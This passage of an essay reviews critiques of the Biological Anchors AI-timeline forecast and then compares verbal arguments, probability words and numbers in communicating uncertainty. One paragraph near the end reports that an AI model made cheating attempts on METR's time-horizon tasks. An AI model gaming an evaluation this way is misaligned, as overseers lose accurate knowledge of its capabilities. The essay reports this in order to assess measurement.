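Yudkowsky calls the requirement meaningless because, he argues, brains and machines use computation in completely different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers could first get 20 watts of power. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would take 20 watts seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more power, and if they had started to match insects when they used about as much power as insects do. He thinks computation is related to ability in this way. The comparison with watts therefore can't settle whether the anchors mean anything, because that depends partly on evidence from AI systems.

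Another of Yudkowsky's objections was much closer to the mistake that people later found. He said that if algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every two to three years, algorithms became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers could then have reproduced any 2021 result with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation. He found this absurd, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006, however much computation people used. He took it as a reason to reject the model, but it could also have been a reason to assume much faster algorithmic progress.

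### Reading the forecast as a bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI the way Cotra describes, through one gigantic training run. He also thinks computing power probably isn't the only obstacle, since developers need training data and suitable environments too.

He values the model for a different reason. If one crude method becomes affordable by a certain year, then by that year somebody will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. The model therefore gives a *soft upper bound* on the date, "soft" because the crude method might not work or something other than computing power might hold it up. From this and his own judgement of the other obstacles, Karnofsky gives a probability for each of three dates, and a range of probabilities that he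 could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra's report supports this reading only in part. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she says the model estimates when the computation for one route to transformative AI will be affordable. That by itself should make her probabilities too low, but she thinks other distortions raise them, and she recommends treating the results as a rough central estimate. She expects the probabilities to be too high for the next few years, when other obstacles are likely to matter, and too low for dates like 2075, by which time someone will probably have found another route.

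Cotra started with something like an upper bound and turned it into a central estimate with an adjustment that she admits combines many considerations in her head. This makes the forecast hard to judge, because transformative AI arriving 20 years earlier than forecast could make a central estimate wrong but not an upper bound.

Yudkowsky denied that the model gives even a soft upper bound, because the crude method might never produce human-level intelligence. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. His imaginary opponents objected that if the method might not work at all, he couldn't also say that 2050 was predictably too late. He granted that there was "some justice" in this, and answered that the model tells us very little about the date and that he had separate reasons for expecting AI sooner.

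Commenters also defended the anchors by arguing that, although nobody knows how efficiently a machine can use computation compared with a brain, people can estimate this from existing AI systems. They can look at how much computation systems have used to match people at different tasks, and how that amount changes over time. On this view, the anchors are useful unless the uncertainty in converting brain computation to machine computation outweighs everything else. One commenter added that somebody who had no idea whether to expect AI in one year or in 10,000 would learn a great deal from estimates of how much the brain and evolution had computed.

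### Whether the range told anyone anything new

Before 2020, Barnett thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 11 years after her report, and a 22% chance that it comes after 2100. This range was almost what he already believed, so he saw no reason to change his mind. He thought the report was a good answer to people like the economist Robin Hanson who expected AI to be centuries away, but he knew few people who took such long timelines seriously.

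Someone who had given a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2100 would have had a good reason to raise that estimate. Karnofsky says he has this kind of reader in mind, since most people's instinct is that such AI is nowhere close. He also says the model gives no positive argument against short timelines to someone who holds them for unrelated reasons.

People who relied on the report still disagreed widely about when to expect AI. Karnofsky's median was about 40 years away, but several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at medians of 15 years or less. The model could change the mind of someone who expected AI in the 23rd century, but it did little to settle whether to expect it in the 2030s or the 2060s.

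Barnett thought the published range should have been even wider. Cotra had entered the growth rates as single values, so the results left out any uncertainty about them. He also thought her hardware forecast was too optimistic, because the price of computation had recently been halving every 3 to 4 years instead of every 2.5. He gave an 80% chance that the milestones would come later than she predicted, and expected the corrected dates to be more uncertain too.

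A commenter replied that more uncertainty about growth should also raise the chance of AI before 2030, because growth might be faster than Cotra assumed as well as slower. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who think doubt should always make the forecast later. If someone is so unsure that her median estimate is 50,000 years from now, she is also about 99% sure that human-level AI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years, which is an extremely confident claim. This is close to the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, except that people use their ignorance as evidence that AI will come late rather than that it will be safe.

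### Which of the bounds have held

The upper bound has held up so far. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that more computation has mostly kept improving AI systems predictably, and that no new paradigm has replaced the methods of 2020. He sees a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began to let models do more computation before answering, but he doesn't think this is the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind. Today's systems are far more capable than GPT-4. This makes Karnofsky's assumption look better than it did in 2021, though it isn't a strict test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers have changed more than the size of the networks.

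Karnofsky's limits on the probability of early dates have held up less well. He couldn't see why anyone would put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. By Alexander's account, informed opinion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and anyone whose median is 2030 exceeds that limit. The view Karnofsky found hard to understand has become common, though AI could still arrive late enough to prove him right.

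An upper bound on the computation needed can support "probably by 2060" but not "probably not by 2036", because much less might be enough. Karnofsky based the second claim on his own judgement that several uncertain things would all have to go right.

### How a growth rate spoiled the forecast

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates with data from Epoch AI. He was checking a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of the comparison applies to her model too. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. (That is faster than the 2.5-fold from Cotra's long-run rates, perhaps because she expected faster growth before 2025.)

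Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she roughly predicted the huge construction of data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 3 times. In orders of magnitude, that difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

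She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 to the same level of performance. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest, and the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

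Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark but not yet on a transformative system, which might also need progress on vision, language and movement at once. She said that readers might reasonably adjust the rate in the other direction. Later research found that measured progress is ten times faster on hard tasks, where people haven't already made the obvious improvements, than on easy ones, such as recognising images as well as systems did in 2012.

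The simple version of her model shows how much this mattered. Compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows steadily to 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's estimate) | 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| 1.7-fold (her source, without her adjustment) | 3.1-fold | 2043 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI), with her other rates | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
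| 3-fold, with Epoch AI's other rates as well | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Her adjustment alone moved the date by about six years. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030. The match with current opinion doesn't prove the corrected model right, because nobody has built such a system yet and current opinion could be wrong. The data on growth rates are much better evidence, and they show that this input was wrong.

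The wide range for the requirement did little to make early dates more likely. With growth of only 2.5-fold a year, a date of 2031 would need a requirement of about 10^27.4 FLOP. That is seven orders of magnitude below the median and lower even than the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at 5%. Her model could produce an early date only if the requirement was unexpectedly low or growth before 2025 was faster, which helps explain why it gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as today's median.

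The choice of anchors made little difference. Alexander considers the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible, and says that removing all the others barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Critics and supporters had argued at length about the evolution anchor, including its treatment of tiny worms, while the growth rate that mattered most got a few paragraphs. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to noticing this. He mainly objected that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, but he briefly added that the estimate of algorithmic progress was weak.

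Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the more general problem. Alexander quotes him as saying the model was overconfident because it used "static singular values" for the fall in computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency. Barnett had made the same criticism but expected later dates, whereas Hobbhahn argued for earlier ones in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. By December 2023, Hobbhahn's median was 2030 or earlier. He had two more years of data on algorithms than Cotra did.

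Without knowing which of them was right, she could have kept her model but assigned a 20% chance to effective compute growing tenfold every year. With growth that fast, effective compute passes the median requirement in about 2031, so the chance of transformative AI being affordable by then is about 50%. Her overall chance for 2031 would have been 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, instead of 10%. Adding a chance of unusually slow growth in the same way would have widened her range on the late side too.

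In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalls that the original model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which was close to her overall view at the time. Two years later, she had moved her median to about 2040.

The model is still worth keeping, although Yudkowsky was right that the wide range and the alternative calculations didn't make its answer reliable. Crox could find the mistake only because Cotra had written down each rate separately, with her reasons, so that other people could replace it. An unexplained hunch that AI will arrive in 2050 has no separate inputs to correct. But someone who used the published probabilities to make plans in 2020 would have given too little weight to the next ten years.

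### What newer estimates of algorithmic progress imply

The rate of algorithmic progress, which caused the forecast's error, is still very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates threefold a year, and another estimate is about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. Estimates are higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year, for *catch-up progress*, the fall in the computation a developer needs to match a result someone else has already achieved. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can copy methods that work and may be able to train on the earlier system's answers.

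These estimates have very different consequences. If computing power itself grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, and each rate of algorithmic progress has held since 2020, effective compute passes Cotra's median requirement in these years:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Year in which effective compute passes 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (1-fold) | 2041 |
| 3-fold | 2031 |
| 6-fold | 2029 |
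| 50-fold | 2025 |

Changing the value from 1 to 50 moves the forecast date by 16 years, even when the requirement stays the same. A new version of the model that enters only "3" would use a better number but repeat the original mistake of entering a single value instead of a range.

The last row can be checked, because 2025 has passed and transformative AI hasn't arrived. If algorithms had improved 50-fold a year, the requirement would have to be higher than Cotra's median, or computing power would have to be the wrong thing to measure. A forecaster who raises her estimate of past progress should therefore usually raise her estimate of the requirement too, since AI systems have already benefited from that progress without becoming transformative. If she draws the two values independently, transformative AI will already exist in many of her simulations, and she should remove those before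 calculating a range.

She also has to choose the kind of progress that fits her question. Catch-up progress matters to a government that wants to know how soon after the first transformative system many other developers could afford one. Frontier progress is more relevant to the date of the first system, because the first developer has nobody to copy. If she used the catch-up figure of 16- to 60-fold for that date, she would make AI look much closer than the evidence suggests.

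## When a verbal argument is more honest than a number

A forecaster who can't tell whether algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year could leave out the number and explain her reasoning in words. That can be more honest than guessing a number, depending on what the words replace.

A writer who changes "a 70% chance" to "likely" has swapped a number for a *probability word*. She still has an estimate in mind, but her readers have to work it out. A *verbal argument* gives reasons for a conclusion without estimating the quantity. "Nobody has convincingly emulated a worm with 302 neurons, so a company shouldn't budget for a human emulation next year" is a verbal argument. It includes a number, but no hidden estimate of when emulation will arrive. People easily confuse these two practices, and most experiments on words and numbers test only probability words.

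### Yudkowsky's case against invented numbers

Thirteen years before he attacked Biological Anchors, Yudkowsky advised people not to turn gut feelings into probabilities in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008). His main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. Physicists had published papers arguing from several angles that it couldn't. At a conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker replied that the papers might be wrong. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in the theory, model or calculations and, if there was an error, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world.

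Multiplying the two gives at least one in a million. With almost seven billion people alive at the time, that is about 7,000 expected deaths, which would be a strong reason to cancel the experiment.

Yudkowsky accepts the reasoning that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen then. He objects to the numbers, because they give a shaky argument an "undue air of authority". They also suggest that another safety paper could lower the risk enough to go ahead. But any new paper might contain an error too, so he thinks the speaker would have given the same numbers whatever physicists had published. (He gives this a probability of 75%, perhaps as a joke.)

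He would rather debate whether, as a general rule, we should ban physics experiments whenever we can't be absolutely certain of the argument for their safety. He expects people who consider that question to remember more past cases and notice more of the consequences of a ban.

One of the speaker's numbers is easier to defend than the other. Someone could roughly estimate the chance of an error by counting how often physicists find serious errors in published papers, but there is no way to count how often such an error has led to the end of the world. The words "at least" make the second number even harder to defend, because the speaker would need evidence that the chance isn't one in a billion.

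Yudkowsky also argues more generally that people can sometimes handle uncertainty better without assigning probabilities. A baseball player catches a ball by watching it, and would probably do worse if he tried to give each landing spot a probability. Calling a feeling "one in a thousand" doesn't mean that such events will happen one time in a thousand.

Yudkowsky admits that his advice leaves him with inconsistent beliefs. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider. Yet he doesn't think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" with only about one error. Such inconsistencies can lead people to accept bad combinations of bets, as in Elga's example. He replies that accuracy matters more than consistency, and that changing one number to agree with the other wouldn't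 make either more accurate.

### Alexander's case for rough numbers

Scott Alexander defends using made-up numbers. He recalls a probability class in which the teacher asked students to suppose that a computer had a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student refused because nobody could know the true figure. Alexander answers that even a made-up 5% conveys that breakdowns are unusual. If the true figure is 20%, someone who says 5% is still better informed than someone who treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

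His better example is a well-known question about how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her screening test is positive. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer will test positive, and so will about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or 7.8%, though most doctors say about 80%.

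Alexander then imagines a doctor who can't remember how common breast cancer is. If she guesses 3% instead of 1%, the calculation gives 20%, and if she guesses 0.3%, it gives 2.4%. Both answers are much closer to the truth than 80%. She would have to believe that about a third of the women had cancer to get 80%.

Writing down numbers can also expose inconsistent values. Alexander mentions an experiment in which people were willing to spend about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Someone who wrote down how much she would pay per bird would notice that her two figures differed by a factor of about a hundred.

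Yudkowsky and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky grants that almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling, and that putting numbers on feelings can reveal contradictions. Alexander grants that calculations with invented numbers can lead people to absurd decisions, such as giving everything they own to a cult. He wants to use such calculations as a second opinion. His rule is to make up numbers when the errors in the guesses are likely to be smaller than the errors in reasoning without numbers.

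This rule explains why arithmetic helps the doctor but not the speaker at the conference. The doctor knows roughly how common breast cancer is, but her intuition combines the facts badly. The speaker only had to multiply two numbers, but had no idea what one of them was.

Yudkowsky offers no data on how well invented probabilities perform. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts became less accurate when rounded to a few values, so probabilities based largely on judgement can contain information, at least about events a few months away.

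### Molecules and memory chips

The 2008 roadmap estimates that simulating a human brain in real time at the level of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s. Such a simulation could be out of reach even if that figure were badly wrong. The estimate assumes 10^25 things to update, 10^15 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. If each update took only one operation, the simulation would still need 10^40 FLOP/s. If the number of things and the update rate were also each a million times too high, it would need 10^28 FLOP/s, more than four billion times the peak speed of the machine on which Feng and colleagues ran their human-scale model.

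An author can therefore write that a brain has too many molecules, moving too fast, for any computer we could build soon to simulate. This claim rests on a bound that comes from counting, so Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to it. The objection would apply if she added that such a simulation has a 0.1% chance of happening by 2060. She can't tell 0.1% from 0.001%, and a laboratory choosing a computer this year would buy the same one in either case.

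Comparing two hardware plans requires numbers. Suppose a laboratory wants to simulate a mouse brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and can buy either four or eight chips with 288 gigabytes each. Four chips hold 1.15 terabytes, which is enough only near the bottom of the range, while eight hold 2.3, which is enough for all of it. "Memory is the main constraint, so buy plenty" is a reasonable argument, but the laboratory can't use it to decide whether four chips are enough.

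Suppose that each chip costs $40,000, and that ordering four more later would cause a delay costing $100,000. Eight chips cost $320,000. Starting with four costs $160,000, plus $260,000 if they are too few. Starting with four is cheaper on average only if there is at least a 38% chance that four are enough. If every value between 1 and 2 terabytes is equally likely, that chance is 15%, so the laboratory should buy eight.

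The assumption behind the 15% is made up, as Alexander would recommend. But a colleague who disagrees can see exactly what to dispute and that the chance would have to be more than twice as high to change the decision, neither of which she could tell from the word "plenty".

### What happens when a word replaces a percentage

Many organisations give probability words official meanings. In NATO intelligence reports, "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested how well 1,202 people from Canada and the United States understood such words.

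Participants saw NATO's scale and then read an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the chance that half of them would survive, or die, as a word, a range of percentages, or both. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values it could be. These are the results for the 902 people who saw the scale with its percentages:

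| What the report gave | Best estimate was inside NATO's range | Average share of a participant's range inside NATO's | Average distance from the middle of NATO's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 21 percentage points |
| Word and percentages | 69% | 72% | 14 percentage points |
| Percentages only | 69% | 75% | 15 percentage points |

The median estimate was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", so many people learned little from the words. Some may have answered 50% because they didn't know what else to say. Among those who got only a word, 11% answered about 50% and gave almost identical lowest and highest values, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. When Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who had answered 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges.

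The comparison favours percentages, because people who got "60% – 90%" could still see it when they answered, while people who got "likely" had to remember the scale. Even so, about three in ten of the people given percentages gave a best estimate outside the range. Inattention probably explains some of the errors in all three groups.

Adding a word to the percentages made no measurable difference here, but it can mislead readers. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the risk of side effects from a cancer treatment. They overestimated the risk when it was given as "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" was added.

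A forecaster might still choose words over numbers to protect her reputation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested whether this works in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined that a financial adviser had told them how likely a stock was to rise substantially. Some read that a rise was "unlikely" or had about a 20% chance (25% in the larger experiment), and others read that it was "likely" or had a 70% or 75% chance. They imagined acting on the forecast, learned what had happened to the stock, and rated the adviser.

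Which format was more credible depended on the forecast and the outcome. When the forecast gave a low chance that the stock would rise, the adviser who had used a number got better ratings if it rose, and the adviser who had said "unlikely" got better ratings if it fell. When the forecast gave a high chance, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice people read into a forecast. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so it looks wise if the stock falls and foolish if it rises. "A 20% chance" of a large gain can sound like a reason to buy, so its message is less clear.

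These ratings are weak evidence of whether people can recognise a good forecaster. A stock with a 20% chance of rising should rise one time in five, so a single rise doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

People also have to combine probabilities. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 people, in which participants averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Those given exact numbers were more accurate than those given words, among both intelligence analysts and non-experts, partly because they were more likely to calculate instead of guessing.

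But in the last experiment, people who got ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" did no better than people who got words. An author who publishes ranges for several factors should therefore combine them herself. If a plan has four independent steps and each is "likely" on NATO's scale (60% to 90%), the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 0.6^4 = 13%, which is "unlikely" on the same scale, to 0.9^4 = 66%, which is "likely".

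None of these experiments tested a verbal argument, so they can't show whether reasons without an estimate inform people better or worse than a number does. It also makes no sense to ask whether readers recover the sender's number when the sender has none. Collins and Mandel recommend numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice, but nobody in their experiments read such an argument.

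Researchers could test this directly by giving one group the argument about counting molecules, a second group only the figure of 10^43 FLOP/s, and a third group both. They could then tell everyone that the roadmap had counted 1,000 times too many molecules, and ask whether the simulation was now possible. People who had understood the argument should hardly change their minds.

### The IPCC's scheme for choosing a form

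The IPCC's climate scientists have a more flexible approach than always using words or always using numbers. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to choose the most informative kind of statement that the evidence supports. They describe six grades:

| Grade | What the evidence supports | What authors should report |
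|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or scientists can't measure or don't understand what determines it | The amount of evidence, how far experts agree, and which factors matter |
| B | The direction of a change, but not its size | The direction, and why they don't expect the opposite |
| C | An order of magnitude | The estimate, and the assumptions behind it |
| D | A range | The range, what determines its ends, and a probability if possible |
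| E | A probability for an event or outcome | The probability, and the assumptions behind it |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or several percentiles, including the extremes |

The note credits Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, who argued in 2005 that existing schemes failed to communicate deep uncertainty and proposed sorting claims by how well people understand them. *Expressions of likelihood and confidence in the IPCC uncertainty assessment process* (Risbey and Kandlikar, 2007) applied this graded approach to the IPCC. According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, their work influenced the guidance for the panel's 2007 report.

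Authors can also report their *confidence* in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This rating isn't meant to be read as a probability. The IPCC's next report, for example, described 1983–2012 as "likely" the warmest 30 years of the last 1,400 in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "medium confidence" describes how well supported that probability is.

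Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. In that case they should give a grade A statement, without a probability.

### Three claims about brains and AI

The claim "A faithful emulation of a human brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s" is grade A because nobody knows which level of detail is enough. An author should list the possible levels and say what would decide between them. She can make a grade B claim that adding glial cells to a given model would raise its computing requirement, because the computer would have more to update. If she specifies a model of individual neurons and their spikes, she can probably give an order of magnitude, which is grade C.

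For the claim "A computer needs 10^15 FLOP/s to do the brain's tasks," Carlsmith's evidence supports a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the computing power that would be enough, with an explanation of which inputs determine the ends of the range. This is grade D on the IPCC's scale, a range without a probability. His claim that 10^21 FLOP/s is more than 90% likely to be enough has the form of grade E, which is for probabilities. But the IPCC reserves grade E for findings with high confidence, and someone who thinks his simple models leave out too much biology wouldn't have that confidence.

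For the claim "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours", the evidence supports at most grade C, and perhaps not even that, if the claim is about what the model could do without cheating. METR's interval is 5 to 40 hours, but counting the model's cheating attempts as successes instead of failures gives more than 270 hours, so even the order of magnitude depends on the scoring rule. Grade D is reasonable for the narrower claim about METR's tasks under its standard rule.

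Choosing a grade under the scheme still takes judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate how much they don't understand about a system's structure, which could lead them to choose too high a grade. Experts can also be tempted to choose too low a grade, because if they say only that the evidence is limited, they can never be wrong about the quantity.

### What words cost

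Organisations define probability words differently. An event with a 95% chance can be "likely" on the IPCC's scale, where the word covers 66% to 100%, but is "highly likely" on NATO's. The IPCC's guidance also warns that people may interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

Vague words are also hard to score. If someone says that human-level AI is "quite possible" by 2035, no outcome will prove her wrong. Mandel and Irwin mention this as one possible reason people prefer to give probabilities in words, even though they generally prefer to receive numbers. In one study of US National Weather Service tweets, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

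Verbal arguments have a different problem, which is that they don't show how much each reason counts. For example, Carlsmith's two evolutionary arguments point in opposite directions on how much computing power the brain's tasks need. Both are plausible, but words alone don't show which effect is larger. An author who mentioned only one could sound convincing.

Despite these drawbacks, a verbal argument is better when no available method can produce a meaningful number, as with the chance that an error in a physics paper means the end of the world. An author can test this by asking what finding would make her halve the number. If she can't think of one, the number probably isn't based on evidence. A verbal argument is also enough when the decision depends only on a direction or a bound. But if other people have to combine her conclusion with their own estimates, she should give them at least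 a rough range, or they will have to invent one.

### How to make a verbal argument easier to check

An author who argues in words can still say what would prove her wrong. If simulating a brain molecule by molecule in real time takes 10^43 FLOP/s, simulating one of its 10^11 neurons takes about 10^32 FLOP/s, which is far beyond today's computers. She could therefore write that her argument fails if anyone simulates one neuron this way before 2040. This gives critics a test without requiring her to estimate a date for the whole brain.

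A bound also makes an argument easier to check. "Far out of reach" is vague, but "more than 10^28 FLOP/s" is false if somebody finds a way to run the same simulation with 10^25. The author can state the bound without claiming to know how far above 10^28 the true requirement is.

Someone who has done a calculation with invented inputs can publish it as an illustration, but people may repeat the result without that label. It is safer to publish at least two versions with different inputs and no average. In the collider example, she could keep the 1-in-1,000 chance of an error and vary the chance that an error means disaster. The calculation gives about 7,000 expected deaths if that second chance is 1 in 1,000, and 0.007 if it is one in a billion. Anyone who sees both results will realise that the answer depends almost entirely on a number nobody knows.
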